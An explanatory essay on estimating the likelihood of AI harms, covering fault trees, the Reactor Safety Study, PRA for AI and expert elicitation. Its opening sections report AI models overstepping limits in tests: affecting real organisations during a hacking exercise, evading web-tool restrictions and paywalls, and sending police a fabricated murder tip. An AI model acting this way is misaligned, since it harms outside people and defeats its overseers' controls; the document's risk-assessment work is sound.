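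Finding the same four again is reassuring, but it would be more so if people or a different company's model had done the reading, because two searches that rely on similar tools can miss the same incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the legal duty to report an incident starts only when a company knows about it. Few developers could afford a search on this scale. If an incident takes seven months to find, California's 15-day deadline starts only after those seven months. Ranking companies by reported incidents will also favor developers that never search, because they will have fewer incidents to report.

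Exposure complicates these estimates at least as much as detection does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The rates differ widely between this case and the others.

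| Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of one exercise, internet deliberately on | 1 in 5 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 hacking tests in which internet access was possible | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures is the rate at which Claude misbehaves. In many of the transcripts in the last row, the model had no opportunity to reach anyone's computer. The rows also count different things. The institute counts runs, while Anthropic counts incidents, and The Next Web reports that one of those incidents covers four separate runs in which a model attacked the same company's website. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, so they aren't independent, just as two pumps on one power supply aren't. In both sets of tests, the models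 also ran without the safeguards that protect released versions.

The institute's figure is the most useful of the three because it comes with an exact account of what the model was doing and how many chances it had to go wrong. With only 43 runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. That range is still narrow enough to show whether a later model does much better on the same exercise. The figure doesn't measure how often a released model would do such things for ordinary customers.

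Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a wider set of examples in four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Such examples can show which failures occur, but calculating their rates would require a count of the runs in which each was possible and an estimate of how many cases the search missed.

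One such report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the error "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

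A safety engineer would recognise this as a near miss, because the instructions and the monitoring failed but a third safeguard, the spam filter, held. From that, the developer would know what to repair. An analyst could also estimate how often such a filter lets a false tip through, and so how likely the mistake was to send a detective after an innocent person. To do the same for a catastrophe, the analyst would have to know which further safeguards stand between a model that ignores a restriction on a website and an event that kills a million people, and how often each of them fails. Nuclear engineers have a model of the plant for this. Ziosi and colleagues note that the relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control.

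## Estimating likelihood by breaking a scenario into steps

Engineers can estimate how often an accident will happen even if it has never happened, provided they know which events lead up to it. Those events are usually more common than the accident, so some records of them exist. By 1975, for example, no American water-cooled power reactor had melted its core, but utilities had plenty of experience with stuck valves, broken pumps and operators' mistakes. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the chances of such events to estimate the chance of the accident.

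### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backward from an accident to its causes. Analysts put the unwanted event at the top, list its possible causes below it, and repeat this for each cause until they reach events whose likelihood they know. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling works only if its tank has water and at least one of its two pumps runs. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The top event, "emergency cooling fails", has an OR gate below it because either a lack of water or a lack of pumping would cause it. "No pumping" has an AND gate below it because both pumps must fail.

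- **AND gate:** multiply the chance of the first failure by the chance of the second *given the first*. Pump A fails to start 1 time in 100. The same crew maintains both pumps, so when A fails, B fails 1 time in 20. Both fail 1 time in 2,000. An analyst who treated the pumps as independent, each failing 1 time in 100, would get 1 in 10,000.
- **OR gate:** add the chances and subtract the overlap. The tank's valve sticks 1 time in 1,000, so emergency cooling fails with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015. The overlap is too small to matter here.

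The finished tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of failures that cause the top event. In this example they are the stuck valve alone and the failure of both pumps. Aviation's single-failure rule in effect bans single-member cut sets when the top event is catastrophic.

An event tree runs forward. It starts from a first event, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Each branch has a conditional probability, which analysts often take from a fault tree. If pipes break once in 1,000 years and the building around the reactor fails to contain one core melt in ten, the tree has three end points:

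| Emergency cooling | Containment building | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melt | About 1 in 1,000 years |
| Fails (0.0015) | Holds (0.9) | Core melts, little radioactivity escapes | About 1 in 740,000 years |
| Fails (0.0015) | Fails (0.1) | Core melts, much radioactivity escapes | About 1 in 6.7 million years |

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had to rely on opinion to estimate the likelihood of a reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts in 1957 about an accident that could kill 3,400 people. It put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

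In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided to calculate the likelihood of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the project, which took 60 people three years. It produced the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator. The team drew event trees with thousands of possible paths from a first failure to a release of radioactivity. It used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, pipes and valves and about operating and maintenance errors. It then analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census figures to estimate deaths.

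The team calculated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths would happen once in 100 million reactor-years.

By then, reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record puts the upper bound at about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, 300 times the team's estimate. Support for the lower figure had to come entirely from the trees and the component data.

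Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five. It conceded that nobody could prove the trees contained every possible accident, but thought an omission was unlikely to change the total much. It also warned against multiplying its result by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later reactors would differ from those it had studied. An estimate for an AI model also goes out of date as later models differ from the one studied, and this happens much sooner than with reactors.

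The executive summary compared reactors with more familiar dangers. It estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people, the same as meteorites. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the project, Thomas Wellock writes that AEC officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. He adds that the summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

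After fierce criticism of the work by Rasmussen's team, the NRC asked outside scientists to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Harold Lewis, who led the review, summed up its main finding in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*: the reviewers had no reason to believe that the team had set the risk too high or too low, but were sure that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

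Some in the industry thought the risk was lower than the study estimated. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's mean result was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars 13 times too small, so even a friendly reviewer agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and the accident restored interest in its method. Regulators then used PRA mainly to find weak points in plants. The exact estimate of total risk matters less for that purpose than for proving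 to the public that reactors are safe.

### The estimate and the accident record

Half a century of operation now allows a rough check. The figures for reactor-years are rounded.

| | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1, at Three Mile Island |
| World | About 20,000 | 1 | 5, in three accidents |

If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 were right, the chance of at least one meltdown in the United States would be 22 per cent, and the chance of three or more accidents worldwide would be 8 per cent. Both results suggest the estimate was too low, but neither rules it out. Counting every melted reactor gives a worldwide rate of 1 in 4,000, which is the upper end of the team's range.

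The comparison is loose because the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a type that the team had not studied, and operators everywhere made changes after each accident. But the record doesn't fit well with the suggestion that the result was 12 times too high. That correction would lower the core-melt rate to 1 in 240,000 reactor-years, making even one melt in 20,000 reactor-years unlikely.

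In the late 1980s the NRC updated the work with *Severe Accident Risks*, a study of five plants. Its estimates for accidents that start inside the plant ranged from a few core melts in a million reactor-years to a few in 10,000, a large difference that a single average for all reactors had hidden. Rasmussen's team was right to within a factor of about five, which was a good result for an event nobody had seen. But the team had far better data on valves than anyone has on criminals who use AI agents.

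### The PRA for AI procedure

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, breaks risks into steps in much the same way. A pathway starts from a property of the system, such as an ability or access to a tool, passes through intermediate events, and ends in harm to people, society or the environment. For each link, assessors can note how the danger spreads or grows, for instance when attackers exploit it or many small harms add up.

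Assessors trace pathways both forward and backward. In the power-grid scenario, they work forward from an agent's knowledge of control systems to what somebody could do with it. They also work backward from a two-week outage to what it would take to cause one, such as damage to equipment that takes weeks to replace. The backward search may turn up a route that needs no break-in, such as an agent tricking a supplier into shipping the equipment with dangerous settings.

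The assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

Assessors can use different evidence for each factor. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for the misuse step, after considering whether real attackers would face the same conditions. If tests show convincingly that a model lacks an ability the pathway requires, the first factor can be very low. Where no data exist, assessors rely on expert judgement.

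Assessors assign the result to one of nine likelihood levels, LL-0 to LL-8, for a stated period such as one or five years. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate each level with everyday examples to help assessors picture small probabilities. The last column of this table shows a check of one example from each level.

| Level | Range | Example given | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 up to certainty | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 |
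| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Double six three times in a row | 1 in 47,000 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush on the first deal | 1 in 72,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind | 1 in 4,200 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal | 1 in 650,000 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1.05 million |
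| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid in a given year | The last one hit 66 million years ago |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine | Impossible |

Four of the nine examples belong in a different band, and the one for LL-6 is two bands too high. An assessor who relies on them to understand the scale will misjudge it. There is also no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An estimate of one in a billion would have to be rounded up to LL-1, which overstates it, or down to LL-0, which the framework treats as no risk even for the worst outcomes. Rounding up is the safer choice until somebody adds the missing bands.

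When the assessment is complete, a spreadsheet combines likelihood and severity into a risk level for each scenario and produces a report card. The card shows the highest risk level for each group of system properties and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum because many harmless scenarios could lower an average enough to hide a dangerous one.

The card shows only the maximum, so ten equally likely scenarios get the same level as one. But ten separate scenarios that each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 have a combined yearly chance of about 1 in 100. The spreadsheet also counts all the scenarios in each cell and logs the reasoning, so a reader can work out the total after removing duplicates.

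### The power grid in four steps

The same approach gives a yearly probability for the power-grid attack. The following illustrative figures are for one regional grid:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| A criminal group attempts such an attack during the year | 0.2 |
| An AI agent gives the group useful help | 0.5 |
| The group gets into the control systems | 0.1 |
| The intrusion causes a two-week outage | 0.1 |

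The product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 a year, which is on the boundary between LL-5 and LL-6. In the three-factor formula, the capability factor is 1 because the capability exists, the chance of misuse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Analysts can estimate the chance of intrusion with a fault tree. Suppose the group could get in with a stolen password (0.05), through unpatched software (0.03) or through a supplier (0.02). An OR gate combines these into about 0.1. If a second login step closed the first route, the chance of intrusion would fall to about 0.05 and the yearly risk to about one in 2,000. Halving any other factor would lower the yearly risk by the same amount, so the utility and the developer can look for the factor that is cheapest to reduce.

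All four figures are uncertain. If the true value of each could be twice as high or half as high, the central estimate could be too low or too high by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The resulting range, from about 0.00006 to 0.016, covers four likelihood levels. All four errors would have to go in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and a range of about 0.00025 to 0.004 is more realistic. Analysts usually calculate the range by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each figure thousands of times and records the distribution of the products.

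Breaking the estimate down also shows where it differs from past cases. The near misses in the illustrative break-in record gave a worldwide risk of 2.5 per cent a year, or one attack in 8,000 years for each of 200 regional grids. The four-step estimate is eight times as high, mainly because its third step assumes that 1 attempt in 10 reaches the controls, compared with 1 in 100 in the record. An assessor who uses the higher figure has to show that AI help makes an attempt about ten times as likely to reach the controls.

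Evidence is easier to find for the second step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The case shows that criminals can get substantial help from AI, so a figure of 0.5 may well be too low. It provides little evidence about the third step, because stealing a company's data is different from taking over its industrial controls.

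### One weakness behind two steps

The calculation uses a 1-in-10 chance that an intrusion causes a long outage. That figure is reasonable for an average grid, but the grids that attackers get into are more weakly defended than average. A utility that leaves its passwords unprotected may also have no spare transformers, no separation between its systems and no practised plan for restoring power. If weak defences make both the intrusion and the long outage likely, the last factor may be close to 1 where the intrusion succeeds. With a factor of 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, or one in 100 a year, which is ten times the first answer.

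Such common causes have disabled safety systems at nuclear plants. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

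AI adds another common cause, because a more capable agent could raise the chances of several steps together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection. It reports that most current models of AI risk nonetheless assume independence, usually without justification. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that published attempts at quantification tend to overlook dependencies.

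Checking every pair of factors for dependence takes more work as the number of factors grows. Four factors have six pairs that might depend on each other, and ten have 45. An assessor can save effort by first looking for a condition that would make several steps easier, such as a careless utility, a very capable model or a shared supplier. The assessor can then estimate the whole chain once with that condition and once without it.

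### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, compares two ways of making such estimates more reliable. In one, developed by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate how often an attack starts, how likely it is to get through each step and how much harm it does. They begin with a baseline from historical data, then ask experts how much a model's scores on tests of hacking skill should raise each figure.

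The baseline separates the risk that AI adds from the risk that exists anyway. Suppose that, without AI, the attackers in the grid scenario had a 0.02 chance of getting in instead of 0.1. The yearly probability of an outage from the same attempts would then be 0.0002, so AI accounts for 0.0008 of the 0.001.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Jackson and colleagues proposed such networks in their paper on risk thresholds, using phishing as the example. A regulator might use one to estimate whether a model raises the probability of some harm above a fixed limit.

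A very small network for the power grid needs one extra node, the state of the utility's defences. Suppose that one grid in ten has weak defences, again with illustrative numbers:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attempt gets in | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| An intrusion causes a two-week outage | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Yearly risk, with a 0.1 chance of an AI-assisted attempt | 1 in 12 | 1 in 100,000 |

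The first two rows each average 0.1 across all grids, as in the four-step calculation. But 91 per cent of successful intrusions happen at weakly defended grids, so a successful intrusion leads to a long outage 83 per cent of the time. The average yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 120, roughly eight times the original answer.

An inspection that found strong defences would lower that average to 1 in 100,000, and one that found weak defences would raise it to 1 in 12. One inspection would therefore improve the estimate far more than further debate about the attackers' skills. The network also makes the estimate testable. If all 200 regional grids fitted this description, between one and two such attacks should happen every year, and several years without any would mean that the inputs were too high.

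Larger networks are harder to build. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which nobody has data for. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so if a utility tightens its defences after an attempted break-in and the attackers change their tactics in response, the analyst has to add separate nodes for each period or use another kind of model. Most scenario models also handle such feedback poorly, because they describe one attack on a defender who doesn't react.

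Several people who developed these two methods also wrote the comparison, which describes how the methods work but doesn't test them on the same case. Its conclusion that the field will need several kinds of model is still sensible. A chain of steps is easier to check and is enough to show which safeguard would help most. A network is worth the extra work when one condition affects many steps or when new evidence arrives often. If two models disagree about the size of a risk but agree on which safeguard reduces it more, a developer can act on that ranking.

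Workshop participants also doubted that finer detail is worthwhile when data are poor. A network with hundreds of guessed entries can look more scientific than four guessed factors but be less reliable.

### Long chains and missing pathways

Splitting a pathway into too many steps can lower an estimate even when the assessor has learned nothing new. Suppose an assessor gives the intrusion step a probability of 0.1, then replaces it with five smaller steps: find a target, get a password, enter the office network, cross to the control network and avoid detection. For the combined probability to stay at 0.1, each step needs a probability of about 0.63. An assessor who is unsure and writes 0.5 for each gets 0.03, less than a third of the earlier figure.

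People are often reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. They may also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a group that has already crossed into the control network is probably skilled enough to avoid detection as well.

The best-known chain of this kind in AI is Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns it into an interactive calculation with six probabilities, by default covering the period to 2070. The first three are that advanced planning systems will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. The remaining steps lead to an existential catastrophe. One set of example inputs gives a total of 0.37 per cent, while the median from AI safety researchers who reviewed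 Carlsmith's report is 9.15 per cent, about 25 times as high. An average difference of only 1.7 times in each of the six probabilities produces that gap, so two people can differ fairly little on every step and still reach very different totals.

A few reviewers left answers blank because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into steps. Other critics distrust any long argument of this kind, since a single false premise defeats the conclusion. Their distrust is reasonable, because a detailed story often sounds more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a good way to correct for this. But a low product shows only that this particular route is unlikely, and the same catastrophe might happen another way.

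Missing pathways also leave the total too low. The four-step calculation covers criminals who break in with an agent's help. It leaves out the tricked supplier, a bribed employee who uses an agent to plan the sabotage, and an agent that damages the grid while pursuing some other task. If each of these three also had a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the total would be about four in 1,000, and refining the original four factors would not reveal the difference.

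Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds for this reason. Rasmussen's team could at least argue that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, which limited the number of routes the team had to search. Catastrophes from general-purpose AI have no such required step. An assessor can add a branch for "all other routes" and estimate its probability from how often past incidents followed a path that nobody had listed, but the estimate will be rough.

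A developer can still use a lower bound to decide which of the known pathways to close first. The bound can also show that a risk is too high, if those pathways alone put it over the limit, but not that a risk is low enough.

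## Estimating likelihood from expert judgement

Some of the numbers in the power-grid calculation can't be taken from records or tests. No database shows how often an AI-assisted break-in reaches a utility's control systems, for example, so an assessor has to ask experts for an estimate. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to get one because the most senior person often speaks first and the others adjust their answers to match, two people may answer different questions without noticing, and nobody checks how accurate each person's past estimates were. Structured expert elicitation replaces the meeting with a fixed procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

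### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Delphi dates from the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used it for military questions. It usually runs as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and write down their reasons.
3. The coordinator circulates the answers and the reasons without names.
4. Each expert revises the first answer or keeps it. The coordinator may repeat steps 3 and 4.
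5. The coordinator reports the average and the disagreement that remains.

When experts give their estimates anonymously, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then change their answer without public embarrassment. The estimates tend to converge over successive rounds, but agreement doesn't make them correct. In an early RAND trial, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones differed by a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether any were close to the true number.

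The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then compare answers in a moderated discussion meant to clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence. They don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert estimates again in private, and the coordinator combines the results mathematically.

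Because the experts choose their own level of confidence, the coordinator has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 per cent, and they are 60 per cent confident that the true value is between 4 and 20 per cent. To turn this into a 90 per cent range, the coordinator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives 1 to 25 per cent.

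Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed around 1990, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer "seed" questions whose answers are unknown to them but which the coordinator knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they judge the truth to have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The coordinator then calculates two scores. Calibration measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match what happened. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because a very wide range can contain the right answer without being useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a chosen minimum.

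### Equal weights against performance weights

Three experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attempt gets into a grid's control systems. They have also answered 20 seed questions, giving three values for each. These values divide the possible answers to a question into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 true answers should fall into the four ranges, in that order. All figures are illustrative.

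| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% | 2% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% | 4% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | Below 0.1% | 30% |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the coordinator calculates 2 × 20 × Σ s ln(s/p), where s is the share of true answers that fell into a range and p is the share expected there. For expert C this comes to 20.4. Under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a value at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 times. C gives the narrowest ranges, and half of the true answers fall outside them.

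The combined estimate is (2 + 4 + 30) ÷ 3 = 12 per cent with equal weights and 3 per cent with performance weights. In the four-step calculation for the grid, these estimates give yearly risks of 0.0012 and 0.0003 respectively, which belong in different likelihood bands.

Much of that gap comes from the type of average. The median of the three estimates is 4 per cent, close to the performance-weighted result, and it requires no seed questions. A coordinator who doubts that good seed questions exist can therefore use the median to limit the effect of one extreme answer. The median fails when most of the panel is overconfident in the same direction, and only testing the experts on questions with known answers will reveal this. Researchers have tested performance weights by setting them on some of the seed questions and using them to predict the answers to the others. The performance weights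 were usually more accurate than equal weights, though by a modest margin.

Delphi suits a broad question and a large panel spread over many countries. IDEA works better for a single, well-defined quantity and a handful of people, when the main danger is that they will interpret the question differently. Cooke's method is worth the extra work when the seed questions resemble the real one. For the grid, seed questions could ask for the number of intrusions that utilities will report next quarter, or the results of a security test not yet published. For the loss of control over an AI system, it is hard to think of similar seed questions. The procedures can also be combined. For example, a coordinator can add seed questions to an IDEA exercise and decide on the weights later.

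### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used Delphi for a broad question, asking experts to compare all 24 subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy. They recruited through direct invitations, recommendations from participants, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they could trace through invitations and recommendations, 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, mentions university professors, officials, risk managers from financial companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants.

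The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The questions covered the five years to September 2030.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of severity. In deaths and injuries, the levels are negligible (minor injuries at most), minor (serious injuries but no deaths), substantial (1 to 99 deaths), severe (100 to a million deaths) and catastrophic (more than a million deaths). An expert who gave these levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be estimating a mean severity of 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5 and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

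They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
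|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Mitigation reduced that number to five: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

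The intervals measure how much the panel's average would vary across similar panels, and a mistake shared by every expert would not widen them. Individual experts disagreed far more than the intervals suggest, most of all about how many points to give the catastrophic level. On AI that pursues its own goals, for instance, one expert expected that by 2030 models would do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own and mount long attacks on infrastructure, while others thought that present systems had no goals to pursue.

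Readers also cannot combine the 24 figures into an overall probability. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues reject that reading because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, as the grid attack showed.

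The survey has other limits. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and having experts rate only their own speciality may add to this bias. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent lived in Europe or North America. Nine respondents said they worked for a frontier AI company. There were no seed questions, so the study provides no evidence about whose probabilities are reliable. The mitigation scenario was kept vague to avoid anchoring people on a budget, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The fall of ten percentage points for competitive dynamics may reflect faith in regulation, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall.

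The ranking can still help people choose which risks to examine first, although it also depends on what the experts are asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth when the risks were ranked by severity.

### From a benchmark score to one step of an attack

AI developers publish many test scores that nobody can translate into estimates of harm. If a model solves half of a set of hacking exercises, a utility still doesn't know how the model changes its chance of a break-in. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to attempt such a translation for one step of one attack.

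In their scenario, criminals get into the systems of a large American company through carefully targeted emails, install malware, and then steal data or money. The experts judged only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked. Forecasters in an earlier study had put the chance of success at 25 per cent without AI. Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five exercises of increasing difficulty and, for each, asked how likely the criminals were to succeed with an AI model that could reliably solve that exercise but none harder. The experts had to assume that the criminals had full use of the model, so a developer would have to estimate separately how often its safeguards prevent that.

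They invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, nine came, and two of those left after an hour. Two more had misunderstood the question, and Murray and colleagues removed their answers, which left five complete sets. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per exercise: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. These were their final estimates, including those of the two who left early for the first two exercises:

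| Fastest human time for the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28 to 29% | 25.5 to 30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35 to 45% | 27 to 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32 to 45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55 to 60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70 to 75% | 38% | 58% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to 30–35 per cent, and that a model able to do the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65 per cent.

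No expert believed the mean in the last row. By the end, the five experts held roughly two opinions. Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than competition exercises, and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. The discussions seem to have strengthened the split. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after hearing the others, and one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard an exercise was to how realistic it was. But the discussion also worked as IDEA intends on the first exercise, where one expert went from 75 to 30 per cent.

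The difference between 38 and 75 per cent is small for a risk estimate. Using the higher figure for one step roughly doubles the estimated likelihood of the whole chain, but each likelihood band spans a factor of ten. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to know whether the exercises resemble real attacks. More exercises of the same kind won't show this, but an uplift study might, because it compares people who do a realistic task with AI to people who do it without.

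In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went on to model nine complete attacks. For one of these, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and to do this twice. The work took weeks or months.

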